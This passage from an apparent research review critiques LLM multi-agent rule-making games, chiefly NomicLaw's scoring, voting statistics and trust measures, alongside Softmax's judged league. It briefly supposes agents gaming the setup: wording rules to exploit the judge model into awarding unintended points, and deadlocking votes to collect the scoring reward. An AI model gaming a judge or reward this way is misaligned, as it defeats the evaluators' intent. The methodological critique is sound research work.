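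The league's page offers replays, names winners and rates seven competing policies, with ratings from 1350 to 1624. Softmax has not reported how often proposals pass, what players do about the windfalls or how accurately the judge applies the rules. The ratings don't show any of this, because they measure whole policies, which may differ in their prompts and memory as well as their models, and they reflect the judge's decisions as well as the players' skill. One highlighted game lists the number 89 for its winner, presumably a score. Under the starting rules nobody could finish above 57, because a player with 39 points can gain at most 18 in a turn. Either the players changed the rules or the judge made a mistake, but the number alone doesn't show which.

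A judge's mistake becomes law because its output is also the official record. If the judge forgets to collect the tax from Ruth, the next turn starts with her score 5 points too high, and the error stands unless somebody notices and the judge agrees to correct it. A misreading of a rule can last longer than an arithmetic mistake, because players who see the judge tax both leaders will plan their next moves around that reading. This is close to Suber's acceptance model, except that the players accept the result only because they have no alternative in the simulation. Softmax's description of the league includes no way to overrule the judge, and if the players legislated one, the same judge would have to apply it.

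Even a reliable judge would make mistakes in many games. Suppose a game has ten rules and lasts 12 turns, and the judge applies every rule each turn, for 120 applications in total. If it applies each rule correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 30% of games would be free of errors. Longer rulebooks would lower that share. Players may also learn to word rules to exploit the judge, since the judge model reads the rules they adopt. A cleverly worded rule could lead it to award points that the voters never meant to grant. A researcher could run the judge several times on the same turn to see how often its rulings differ, but this wouldn't catch a mistake the judge makes every time, so a human would still need to check some rulings.

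### The main experiments compared

The table places three of the main experiments beside Suber's original game.

| Choice | Suber's Nomic | NomicLaw | Softmax's league | GovSim-SelfGovern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What players can change | Every rule, some only after transmutation | Proposed laws for a vignette; the procedure is fixed | The rulebook, including the victory threshold | Catch limits, penalties, accounts, the treasury and membership |
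| Do adopted rules take effect? | Yes | No | Yes, every turn | Yes, every round |
| Who adjudicates | A player, whom the others can overrule unanimously | Nobody | A judge model | A program that runs the laws and enforces fixed limits |
| What players gain or lose | Dice points; 10 for opposing a winning proposal; −10 for a failed one | 10 points for a winning proposal; 5 each for an undecided vote | One die for a passed proposal; random windfalls from another | Fish, which agents need to stay in the game |
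| Voting | Unanimity for two circuits, then a simple majority | Each agent picks one of the round's proposals | Majority | Majority |
| What players see or remember | Open play; written rule changes | All earlier proposals, justifications, votes and scores in the run | Debate before each vote; the exact length of the game is undisclosed | A summary of each law's immediate effects; a memory recorded each round |
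| Number of players | Two or more, preferably at least three | Five with the same model, or ten with different models | Three | Five |

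## How does NomicLaw work, and which models won its votes?

Hota and Jokinen, of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, published NomicLaw in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. They gave groups of agents a legal dilemma and had them propose rules, argue for them and vote. The agents had no assigned roles or political views. In groups that mixed ten models, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds, while Llama3 and Gemma3 won one each. The models clearly differed in how often they won, but it is less clear that DeepSeek-R1 was the best of them or that it won by persuasion.

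### How a game runs

Each NomicLaw game uses one of four vignettes about dilemmas in regulating AI: "Self-Driving Collision", "Patterned Discrimination", "Social Graph Scanning" and "AI-Created Symphony". A game has five rounds, all on the same vignette. In each round, every agent writes a rule, justifies it, votes for exactly one proposal and briefly explains the vote. An agent may vote for its own proposal.

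Suppose a self-driving car has injured a pedestrian, and ten agents have to write a rule about who pays. One proposes that the manufacturer always pays, another that every owner must carry insurance, and a third that cars must record their sensor data so a court can assign blame. The manufacturer rule gets four votes, the recording rule three and the insurance rule two, and one agent votes for its own proposal. The manufacturer rule wins, and its author scores 10 points. All ten agents then see the full record of the first round and propose again.

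Hota and Jokinen don't say how many votes a proposal needs, but they count ties as undecided. This suggests that the proposal with the most votes wins, even without a majority, as with four votes out of ten.

The ten models are all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They are DeepSeek-R1, Llama2, Llama3, Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3, Granite3.3, Phi4, and two relatives of Phi4 trained for step-by-step reasoning. Each homogeneous group had five copies of one model and played each vignette once. With ten models, four vignettes and five rounds per game, this gave 1,000 observations, one for each agent in each round. The heterogeneous group had one agent per model and played each vignette six times, which gave 1,200 observations over 24 games and 120 rounds. Hota and Jokinen reset the agents' memories before each game.

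Hota and Jokinen ran significance tests only on the mixed groups. They considered the results from the homogeneous groups descriptive because each model played only one game per vignette.

### What remains of Nomic

NomicLaw keeps Nomic's proposals, votes, points and open record. But its adopted rules have no effect and can't change the procedure, so most of the legal problems in Suber's game don't arise. No proposal can be invalid, and if a group votes in round one that the manufacturer pays and in round two that the owner pays, nobody has to decide which rule prevails.

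In Nomic, players vote on one proposal at a time and can reject it, which leaves the law as it is. In NomicLaw, each agent must vote for one of the proposals, even if it would reject them all. A winning rule was therefore more popular than its rivals, but the group might not have accepted it in a yes-or-no vote.

NomicLaw also has no debate before the vote, so an agent can't suggest a correction to another agent's rule and has to wait for the next round to write its own version. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge leaving out amendment cycles and appeals, and plan to add both.

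### Why deadlock pays

A winning proposal earns 10 points, and each agent rewarded for an undecided vote gets 5. Hota and Jokinen describe the undecided case as "an undecided or tied vote" in one place and "ties or unanimous self-votes" in another. It is unclear from either wording whether all agents get the points when two proposals tie, or only the two agents who wrote them. The difference doesn't matter when all the agents vote for themselves, because every agent's proposal then ties at one vote.

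In a group of ten, such a deadlock earns the agents 50 points in total, five times as much as a win. In a group of five, agents who took turns winning would each get only 10 points over five rounds, whereas they would each get 25 if they all voted for themselves every time.

Deadlock is also in nearly every agent's individual interest. An agent with probability *p* of winning a decided round can expect 10*p* points from it, which exceeds the 5 points from a deadlock only if *p* is above one half, and at most one agent per round can have a *p* that high. Once every agent is voting for itself, none gains by switching. If one votes for a neighbour instead, the neighbour wins with two votes and takes 10 points, while the agent that switched loses the 5 it would have had.

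Suber's Rule 204 also rewards players for withholding support, but a player whose proposal is defeated in Nomic loses 10 points and so has a reason to break a deadlock. No one loses points when NomicLaw deadlocks. Hota and Jokinen intended NomicLaw's points to make agents seek acceptance for their own rules, but an agent that understood the scoring well would often do better by preventing any rule from winning.

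In a homogeneous group, five copies of one model play each other, so a copy of that model wins every decided round. The average agent's win rate is therefore the share of decided rounds divided by five, and it can't exceed 0.20 for any model. Hota and Jokinen report averages of 0.19 for Gemma3, 0.17 for Gemma2, 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.06 for Llama2. Gemma3's 0.19 means that about 19 of its 20 rounds had a winner, and Llama2's 0.06 means that about six did. These rates measure how often copies of a model settle on one proposal, which has little to do with how strong its proposals are. They therefore don't support Hota and Jokinen's conclusion that uniform groups boost weaker models, which they drew because Gemma3 hardly ever won in mixed groups.

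Llama2's agents voted for themselves 87% of the time in these groups, which helps explain the many undecided rounds. If every agent gets 5 points in an undecided round, the Llama2 groups collected about 410 points over their 20 rounds and the Gemma3 groups about 215. Scoring points was the agents' only goal, so by that measure Llama2 did almost twice as well. We can't tell from these totals whether its agents were responding to the scoring, but running the same groups with no points for an undecided vote would be a simple way to test that.

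### Who won in the mixed groups

Of the 120 rounds in the mixed groups, 90 produced a winner and 30 were undecided. The last column of the table gives each model's odds of winning a round divided by DeepSeek-R1's, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Rounds won | Odds relative to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 1 |
| Llama2 | 16 | 0.73 (0.36–1.47) |
| Phi4-Reasoning | 13 | 0.57 (0.27–1.21) |
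| Granite3.3 | 12 | 0.52 (0.25–1.12) |
| Phi4-Mini-Reasoning | 12 | 0.52 (0.25–1.12) |
| Phi4 | 8 | 0.34 (0.14–0.79) |
| Gemma2 | 4 | 0.16 (0.05–0.49) |
| Qwen3 | 2 | 0.08 (0.02–0.35) |
| Gemma3 | 1 | 0.04 (0.01–0.30) |
| Llama3 | 1 | 0.04 (0.01–0.30) |

A quarter of the rounds ended undecided. If ten agents voted at random and the most votes won, about 45% of rounds would end in a tie, so these agents agreed more often than they would by chance. How much more often depends on how many votes a proposal needed to win, which Hota and Jokinen don't specify. If it needed six out of ten, random voting would produce a winner in only about one round in 700, and 90 winners would be far more than expected by chance.

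Newer models didn't always rank higher. Llama2 won 16 rounds while its successor Llama3 won one, and Gemma2 also ranked above Gemma3. The three models whose names or reputations suggest reasoning training (DeepSeek-R1 and the two Phi4 variants) had 46 of the 90 wins, but Llama2, which has no such training, ranked above two of them.

Hota and Jokinen used a chi-square test to check whether the models differed at all. The test compares each model's wins with the number expected if all had equal chances, which is nine each for 90 wins and ten models. It squares each model's distance from nine, divides by nine and adds up the results. DeepSeek-R1 had 21 wins, 12 above nine, which contributes 144/9, or 16, to the total of 48. If the models had equal chances and the rounds were independent, a total that high would occur about three times in ten million.

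This shows that the models differ, but not which one is best. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds and failed to win 99, which gives odds of 0.21. Llama2's odds were 16 to 104, or 0.15, and dividing them by DeepSeek-R1's gives the 0.73 in the table. The confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 1.47, so the data are compatible with Llama2 being the stronger of the two. The intervals for Phi4-Reasoning, Granite3.3 and Phi4-Mini-Reasoning also include 1, so these tests don't separate the top five models. The odds come from a logistic regression that predicts wins from the model alone, so they restate the win counts and aren't additional evidence.

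### Are 120 rounds really 120 observations?

The chi-square test treats rounds as independent, but the five rounds of a game share a vignette and a memory. An agent that wins the first round can propose much the same rule again while the others see its score.

The published figures suggest that DeepSeek-R1 won in streaks. Hota and Jokinen report its win rate as 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.25. They seem to have calculated the deviation across the 24 games, since that method reproduces the 0.04 they report for Llama3, which won once. If DeepSeek-R1 had won each round independently and with the same probability, the standard deviation would have been about 0.17. The variance between its games was therefore about twice what independent rounds would produce, so its 21 wins provide about half as much evidence as they would if the rounds were independent. If the same were true of every model,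 the chi-square total would fall from 48 to about 22. A total that large would still occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the overall difference between the models would remain statistically significant. Smaller differences, such as the one between DeepSeek-R1's 21 wins and Phi4's eight, might not.

Hota and Jokinen checked for such problems with a second regression, a generalised estimating equation, which allows for correlation between observations from the same game. They estimated the correlation at −0.006, which is practically zero, but this is an average over all pairs of observations in a game. Two agents can't both win the same round, which lowers the average, and an agent that keeps winning raises it. These effects can cancel out, so the average can be near zero even when the rounds depend on each other.

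The same regression showed no significant effect of the vignette. Hota and Jokinen conclude that the differences between models hold uniformly across all four vignettes, but the regression can't show this. Because a round has at most one winner, the vignette terms can detect only whether some vignettes produced fewer undecided rounds than others. If DeepSeek-R1 had won only on the collision and Llama2 only on the symphony, those terms could still have been zero. Testing the conclusion would require estimating each model's success on each vignette separately. That would take many more games, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged only about five wins per vignette and most other models fewer than four.

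Hota and Jokinen excluded rounds in which agents produced malformed or inconsistent text, yet they analyse 120 rounds, the full number for 24 games of five rounds each. Either the mixed groups had no such rounds, or the researchers replaced or corrected them. Corrections by hand could affect who wins.

### Which DeepSeek-R1 was it?

Hota and Jokinen ran the models through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, and listed the winner as "deepseek-r1" without giving a size. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Ollama, its DeepSeek-R1 command runs a model with 8 billion by default. DeepSeek made this distilled model by training a smaller Qwen3 model on the large model's output. The programmer Simon Willison had already called Ollama's labels confusing in January 2025, when it offered several distilled models as different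 sizes of DeepSeek-R1.

If Hota and Jokinen used that default, the study's most successful model was a close relative of Qwen3, which won two rounds. The gap between them would then come from the extra training, and it would be wrong to credit the wins to DeepSeek's large model. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the exact version of each model.

### What does a win measure?

Hota and Jokinen treat win rates as a measure of persuasion. They attribute the differences in win rate solely to the models' design and training, because all the models ran with the same settings. But a model's design and training can also help it win in ways other than persuasion.

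Voters see each rule together with its justification, so a rule can win on its own merits or on the strength of its argument. A researcher could separate these effects by showing some voters the rules alone and others the same rules with the justifications swapped. If the same rules won every time, the arguments would have made no difference.

Length or polish may also attract votes. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) checked for an effect of length when language models judged other models' answers. The longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons, a slight advantage that didn't explain the ranking. Hota and Jokinen have published their logs, so others could run the same check on NomicLaw's proposals without playing another game.

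Position in the list is another possible cause. If the ten proposals always appeared in the same order, each model would have had the same place in all 24 games. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models, especially small ones, favoured options near the start of long lists. Reversing the options' numbers made little difference, so the order itself was responsible. But those lists had up to 160 options, and the preference weakened as they got shorter. When the judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* ranked five answers, each position in the list held the top-ranked answer between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measured the bias directly by randomising the order, and also found it low for most models and lower than for people.

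An effect of that size could not turn equal proposals into 21 wins for one model and one for another. The results don't fit a simple order either. DeepSeek-R1 comes first alphabetically, but the next two models, Gemma2 and Gemma3, won only five rounds between them. In Hota and Jokinen's list of models, DeepSeek-R1 comes last. Position could still have decided some close votes, and shuffling the proposals separately for each voter would remove that doubt.

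Hota and Jokinen report a "first-mover" win rate, the share of games in which the round-one proposer's rule eventually prevails. It was 0.12 in mixed groups and 0.25 in homogeneous ones, and they infer that early proposals carry more weight among copies of one model. The measure is hard to interpret because every agent proposes in round one. If "first mover" means the first agent in the list, chance would give about 0.10 in a group of ten and 0.20 in a group of five, as long as every game produced a winner. Group size could then account for nearly all of the difference.

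Self-votes also make wins harder to interpret. If two agents each get two votes from others, but only one of them votes for itself, that agent can win by three votes to two, although both persuaded the same number of voters. An agent's chances also depend on how many of the others are willing to vote for a proposal other than their own. Self-voting can't explain the whole ranking, since Llama3 voted for itself in 44% of rounds and won only one. Still, it would be better to count the votes an agent receives from others. That would also use all 1,200 votes, whereas a count of wins treats a proposal with nine supporters the same as one with three. Suber's scoring for games by mail accounts for this difference by rewarding a proposal according to its share of the vote.

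An agent may also win because it has won before. The voters know who wrote each proposal, since many of their explanations name the author, and they see everyone's score. They may be following the leader, or expecting good rules from an agent that wrote one earlier. To test this, a researcher could remove the names and scores from the later rounds' proposals and have copies of the same models, with no memory of the game, vote on them. If DeepSeek-R1's rules still won, its reputation could not be the reason.

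## Do NomicLaw's voting patterns show trust and alliances?

Hota and Jokinen also used the votes to study how the agents treated one another. They report that agents "spontaneously form alliances, betray trust" and adapt their rhetoric, and that agents promote themselves less and change sides more when a group mixes models. Their evidence comes from comparing voting measures between single-model groups of five and mixed groups of ten. Several measures depend on the number of agents even when everyone votes at random, and none can distinguish a repaid favour from a vote for a good proposal.

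### The measures

In the formulas below, *T* is the number of rounds in a game (five), and *t*₀ is the round in which an agent first joins the winning bloc. That bloc seems to be the agents that voted for the round's winning proposal. The chance columns give the value each measure would take if every agent voted at random.

| Measure | Formula | Five copies of one model | Chance, five agents | Ten different models | Chance, ten agents |
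|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-vote rate | rounds in which the agent votes for itself ÷ *T* | 0.55 to 0.87 in three models | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Reciprocity index | votes returned in the next round ÷ opportunities to return one | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Coalition switch rate | moves into or out of the winning bloc ÷ (*T* − 1) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Bloc stability | rounds in the bloc from *t*₀ to *T* ÷ (*T* − *t*₀ + 1) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
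| Vote volatility | changes of vote ÷ (*T* − 1) | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Edge density | votes cast ÷ possible links between agents | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The chance figures for switching and stability assume that the proposal with the most votes wins and that an undecided round has no winning bloc. The stability figure also excludes agents that never join a winning bloc.

Suppose Granite3.3 votes for itself in round one, for Phi4 in rounds two and three, for DeepSeek-R1 in round four and for Phi4 again in round five. Its self-vote rate is 0.20. It changes its vote at three of four opportunities, so its volatility is 0.75. If Phi4 voted for it in round one and DeepSeek-R1 did so in round two, it returned only Phi4's vote in the next round, so its reciprocity index is 0.50. If its choice wins only in rounds three and four, it enters the winning bloc once and leaves once in four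 opportunities, so its switch rate is 0.50. It is in the bloc for two of the last three rounds, so its stability is 0.67.

The two bloc measures don't depend on who else is in the bloc. Granite3.3 counts as staying in the bloc from round three to round four, even though it switched from voting with Phi4's supporters to voting with DeepSeek-R1's. Two agents that voted together for losing proposals in all five rounds would never enter the bloc. If an alliance is a lasting relationship between particular agents, measuring it would require tracking pairs of agents from round to round.

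### Which differences survive a correction for chance?

The difference in edge density comes entirely from group size. Every agent casts exactly one vote, so a round with *n* agents has *n* votes and *n*(*n* − 1) possible links from one agent to another. The density is therefore always 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.25 for five agents and 0.11 for ten. Hota and Jokinen report exactly these values, with a standard deviation of 0.00. They interpret the higher value as "denser intra-group endorsements", but it would be the same however the agents voted.

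These values are correct only if a vote for oneself counts as a link. Five agents that all voted for themselves would also have a density of 0.25, even though none of them endorsed another agent. *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks* excludes self-links from its definition of density. Under that definition, the homogeneous Llama2 groups would have had a density of about 0.03, because their agents voted for themselves 87% of the time.

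Much of the difference in self-voting remains after allowing for group size. In the homogeneous groups, the self-voting rate was 0.87 for Llama2, 0.74 for Qwen3 and 0.55 for Gemma2. In the mixed groups, rates ranged from 0.03 for Gemma3 to 0.44 for Llama3, so Llama2's rate must have been at least 0.43 lower there and Qwen3's at least 0.30 lower. Going from five agents to ten lowers the chance rate by only 0.10. Gemma2's drop could be as small as 0.11, though most models in the mixed groups scored between 0.15 and 0.33.

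Gemma2's self-voting rate also varied widely between agents in the homogeneous groups. The standard deviation was 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.50 for a rate with that average, so some agents must have voted for themselves nearly every time and others hardly ever. Because Gemma2 played only four homogeneous games, the average may depend heavily on how one or two of them began.

*Complex Networks and Symmetry II* (2010) explains that raw reciprocity is unsuitable for comparing networks of different density, because more links produce more mutual links by chance. The standard correction, given in *Reciprocity of weighted networks* (2012), subtracts the chance value *c* from the observed value *r* and divides by the largest possible excess over chance, which gives (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). That formula is for mutual links within one network, and NomicLaw's index compares one round with the next,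 but the same reasoning applies. With a chance value of 0.20 for the homogeneous groups, their index falls from 0.45 to 0.31. With a chance value of 0.10 for the heterogeneous groups, theirs falls from 0.16 to 0.07. A sizeable difference remains, and agents in the heterogeneous groups returned votes only slightly more often than they would have at random.

Even the corrected difference may not reflect reciprocity, because the index may include self-votes. Its published definition doesn't exclude them, and the edge densities show that Hota and Jokinen counted self-votes as links when they calculated density. If they did the same for reciprocity, an agent that voted for itself twice in a row would count as reciprocating its own vote. In a group where two of the five agents always vote for themselves and the other three vote at random, the reciprocity index pooled across the group would be about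 0.47, slightly above the 0.45 they report, although no agent responds to anyone else's vote. Recalculating the index from the published logs without self-votes would show whether they explain the difference.

The index's maximum also varies between agents. An agent with four supporters can return only one vote in the next round, so it can take up at most a quarter of its opportunities. Popular agents tend to have a lower maximum, and comparisons of models should allow for this.

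Self-voting complicates the volatility result too. Agents in homogeneous groups kept the same vote 57% of the time and those in mixed groups 28%, compared with 20% and 10% expected by chance. After the correction used for reciprocity, these figures become 0.46 and 0.20, so homogeneous groups still look more persistent. Hota and Jokinen suggest that agents stick with a consensus once they reach one. But agents that vote for themselves in every round are also perfectly persistent, and a group of such agents never reaches a consensus. Measuring persistence only in votes for other agents would test their explanation better.

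### Switching and stability

The two bloc measures differ too little between homogeneous and mixed groups to interpret. The switch rate is 0.36 in homogeneous groups and 0.39 in mixed ones, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.25. Stability is 0.53 and 0.55, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32. If these deviations describe individual agents in individual games, with 200 such cases in the homogeneous groups and 240 in the mixed ones, the difference in switching is about 1.2 standard errors and the difference in stability about 0.6. Both figures are too high, because agents in the same game influence each other and aren't independent cases.

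Hota and Jokinen nevertheless draw conflicting conclusions from them. In their results, they credit the mixed groups with "robust bloc cohesion" and describe homogeneous groups as losing long-term stability, but in their discussion they write that stability "remained elevated" in the homogeneous groups. They also write in the introduction that alliances were roughly a quarter more variable in mixed groups, but the switch rate was 8% higher in those groups and vote volatility was 67% higher.

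Homogeneous groups switched less often than random voters would (0.36 against 0.45), and mixed groups switched more often (0.39 against 0.29). These differences may reflect only how large the winning blocs were. If an agent belongs to the winning bloc with probability *q* in every round, regardless of what happened before, it will switch with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A *q* of 0.235 gives the switch rate of the homogeneous groups, and a *q* of 0.265 gives that of the mixed groups. The second value is plausible, since *q* would be about that high if three-quarters of rounds had a winner and the winner averaged about 3.5 votes out of ten.

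Such an agent has no loyalty to anyone, yet its stability would also be about 0.52 in the homogeneous groups and 0.53 in the mixed ones, close to the reported 0.53 and 0.55. Its stability looks high because the formula includes the round in which the agent joins, so an agent that first joins in round five has a stability of 1. The match doesn't prove that the agents ignored earlier rounds, since different habits in different models could average out, but these two measures provide no sign of lasting coalitions.

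### Three types of agent

Hota and Jokinen sort the ten models into three types. "Collaborative Builders", such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama2, have high reciprocity, switch often and win often. "Competitive Soloists" (Gemma2, Gemma3 and Llama3) vote heavily for themselves, have unstable alliances and rarely win. "Stable Consistentists", which include the Phi4 models, Qwen3 and Granite3.3, are cautious and take minority positions.

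Gemma3 doesn't fit the soloist type. In mixed groups, it voted for itself about four times in 120 rounds, a rate of 0.03. This was the lowest of the ten models and well below the chance rate of 0.10. It can't have voted for itself often among its own copies either, since they settled on a winner in about 19 of 20 rounds. Llama3 fits better, with the highest self-vote rate in the mixed groups, 0.44. The standard deviation reported for that rate is 0.00, which can't be the spread across games, because an agent that votes five times per game can only have a rate of 0.4 or 0.6 in a single game, not 0.44.

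The results from the homogeneous groups don't support the labels either. Llama2, labelled a collaborator, had the highest self-vote rate in those groups, followed by Qwen3, labelled a consistentist. The third label also fits Phi4-Reasoning poorly. Phi4-Reasoning won 13 rounds in the mixed groups and mentioned the eventual winner in 43% of its explanations for its votes, more than twice as often as any other model. An agent that habitually took minority positions would be unlikely to do either.

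The types come from two statistical methods. Principal component analysis compresses many measures into a few combined scales, and Ward's clustering repeatedly merges the most similar cases into groups. Hota and Jokinen treat the agreement between the two as support for the types. But both methods used the same voting measures, so a flaw in those measures would affect both. Some of the measures overlap, since persistence is one minus volatility. And Ward's method always produces groups, even if the ten models differ only by chance.

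### Why might an agent return a vote?

Suppose Phi4 votes for Granite3.3's rule that self-driving cars must record their sensor data, and in the next round Granite3.3 votes for Phi4. Granite3.3 may be reciprocating, but it may also be voting for a rule that Phi4 has just copied from Granite3.3's own, or for one that both models would have favoured from the start. If Granite3.3 had also voted for Phi4 in the earlier round, it may only be repeating that vote. Agreement is especially likely between copies of one model, because they have the same preferences. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that they haven't yet checked whether the agents' proposals differ in substance or only in wording. If five copies write nearly the same rule, a vote for another copy's version is weak evidence of an alliance.

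*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) defines trust as voluntarily taking a risk because of what one believes the other player will do, so a returned vote isn't enough to show trust. The standard test is the trust game, in which one player receives, for example, $10 and may send some of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to send back. A NomicLaw agent that votes for another also takes a risk, since it may give up points it would have earned from a deadlock, but the votes don't show whether it expected anything in return.

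*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people in the trust game sometimes send money even when the other player can't return any, which looks more like altruism than trust. NomicLaw could include a similar control by telling the agents which round is the last. Agents should then cast fewer votes meant as investments in that round, but no fewer votes for rules they like.

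The agents' explanations of their votes may not show whether they trust each other. An agent that writes "I support Phi4 because it supported me" may have voted that way for another reason. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) cautions that such explanations are an unreliable guide to why a model acted as it did. Some researchers have still used models' explanations to look for trust in the trust game, partly because a model might send money at random.

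Scripted partners would provide stronger evidence. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), the second player in repeated trust games follows a fixed pattern, so the researchers know what the model is reacting to. In NomicLaw, a script could replace Phi4 and submit the same proposals in every game, but vote for Granite3.3 in only half of them. If Granite3.3 then voted for the script more often in that half, the support must have caused the difference, because the proposed rules were identical. Asking Granite3.3 beforehand which players it expected to vote for it would help test whether its votes followed its expectations.

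A placebo test would take fewer resources. It would give NomicLaw's agents a voting record in which the voters' names had been shuffled. If the agents "returned" votes to their real supporters just as often, they could not have been responding to that support. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used a similar control in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, where groups of agents answered questions and then revised their answers after seeing what the others had written. On difficult arithmetic problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from about 10% to 26%. But accuracy reached 28% when each agent saw only its own earlier answer, and showing agents answers to unrelated questions had much the same effect. They conclude that the improvement came entirely from having another try, not from the other agents' answers.

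"Betrayal" needs still more evidence, because it implies that an agent broke a promise or failed to meet an expectation it had encouraged. NomicLaw has no discussion before the vote in which agents could make promises, and none of its quantitative measures counts broken ones. An agent that supported the insurance rule in one round and the recording rule in the next may simply have preferred the second rule. Hota and Jokinen warn that describing models in human terms can give their rules unwarranted authority, and they don't claim that the models understand law. Their warning is also a good reason to describe these results as vote changes.

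### Group size or mixed models?

Hota and Jokinen attribute the corrected differences in self-voting, reciprocity and volatility to the mixture of models, but every homogeneous group had five agents and every mixed group had ten. Correcting for chance removes only the effect that group size would have on random voters, and size can also change how agents behave. For example, an agent that reads nine rival proposals instead of four is more likely to find one it prefers to its own.

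Flint and colleagues found size effects of this kind in their two-word matching game. All the agents in a group ran the same model, so mixing models could not have caused the effects. For one pair of words, groups based on GPT-4o settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten and 98% with a hundred. For another pair, a Llama model on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more agents running that model favoured "gay". That threshold falls between NomicLaw's two group sizes.

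According to Flint and colleagues, chance agreements early in a game can decide the outcome in a small group, while in a larger group the models' shared tendencies have more time to prevail. Their agents saw only their own last five interactions, but NomicLaw's agents see the whole record, so the group size at which shared tendencies outweigh chance may be different.

However, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how the balance of opinion in a group affected its agents' choices, and found the same general pattern in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence was about the same or slightly stronger, and the models' own biases tended to matter less. But the smallest of these groups was twice as large as NomicLaw's mixed groups, so the result doesn't show what changes between five and ten agents.

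Mixing models can also affect how much the agents agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the correlation between agents' answers and converted it into an effective number of independent agents, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* their correlation. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the fitted correlation was 0.85 for copies of Qwen and 0.54 for a mixture of Qwen, Llama and Ministral. Ten Qwen agents therefore provided about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents, and ten mixed agents about as much as 1.7. Copies of Llama or Ministral alone had correlations of 0.62 to 0.71, so the mixture was more varied than copies of any one of its models. But on a test of graduate-level science questions, the mixture's correlation of 0.56 was practically the same as the 0.55 for copies of Llama. Some of the apparent effect of diversity can therefore come from replacing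 copies of a very uniform model with less uniform ones.

More varied answers don't always help a group. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared groups of equal size on logic problems and found that a mixture beat the best single model by up to 14 percentage points. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams with five agents from each of two models did worse than the better model's own team in six of eight comparisons. After debating, Qwen and Llama together got 34% of the difficult arithmetic problems right, while a team of only Qwen agents got 59%. Llama and Ministral together got 62% on the same problems, well above either model's own team. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that accuracy depended on the strength of the members, with 94% for strong teams and 76% for weak ones, and that diversity didn't explain the ranking. These tests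 have correct answers, so the results may not apply to votes on a law. Still, the effect of mixing depends so much on which models are combined that there is good reason to compare each model with itself.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) shows how to do that while keeping group size fixed. Every team had three agents, a warrior, a forager and a miner, so size can't explain the differences in their scores. For each mixed team, the baseline was the average score of its three models when each played with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams coordinated worse than their baselines, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most did better on basic tasks. Roles also mattered, since one team's coordination score rose from 5.0 to 8.6 when the researchers rotated the roles so that Gemini played the miner instead of the warrior.

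Separating the effects of group size and model diversity in NomicLaw would take four kinds of group: five copies of one model, ten copies of one model, five different models and ten different models. Hota and Jokinen ran the first and the last. To form mixed groups of five, a researcher could repeatedly split the ten models in half at random, so that every model played equally often and met varied opponents. All four kinds would need the same vignettes, the same number of games for each model, and no points for an undecided round. Running six homogeneous games per vignette, as in the mixed groups, would also allow significance tests on the homogeneous results.

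The researcher could then follow each model across the four conditions and correct its scores for chance. If Llama2 kept its self-vote rate of 87% among ten copies but voted for itself much less among five different models, mixing models would explain the drop. If its rate instead fell to 40% among ten copies and stayed near 87% among five different models, the number of agents would. If both rates fell, the four conditions would show how much each change contributed and whether mixing matters more in larger groups.

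## Do the models' proposals and justifications show legal reasoning?

NomicLaw's votes show which proposals the agents preferred but not how they argued, so Hota and Jokinen sorted the agents' writing by theme. They found that most of it appealed to fairness or legality. This is weak evidence of legal reasoning, because an agent can call a rule fair without working out what it would do.

### Ten themes from legal theory

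Hota and Jokinen used Llama3 and Gemma3 to label each proposed rule, each justification for a rule and each explanation of a vote with one dominant theme from a list of ten. They based the themes on schools of legal theory. Harm, for example, comes from utilitarianism and tort law, and consent from liberalism and social contract theory.

Human coders labelled a random tenth of the 2,200 records for comparison. Hota and Jokinen measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Llama3's agreement with the humans was 0.76 for rules, 0.71 for reasons and 0.84 for explanations of votes. Gemma3's was 0.72, 0.61 and 0.82. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, a kappa of 0.61 means that the coders chose the same label for about 73% of the texts. This level of agreement is good enough for describing broad trends.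 But both models also played the game, so they labelled some of their own texts, and the published figures don't show whether they labelled those differently from other texts.

Allowing only one theme per text also loses information. A rule that makes carmakers pay for injuries and publish their sensor data is about responsibility, harm and transparency, but the coder can record only one.

The table gives the main results for eight themes. The other two are rights and responsibility.

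| Theme | Typical phrase | Mixed groups | Homogeneous groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | "ensures fair access" | 40–60% | Often over 70% of proposals |
| Legality | "complies with regulation" | 15–25% | 20–30% |
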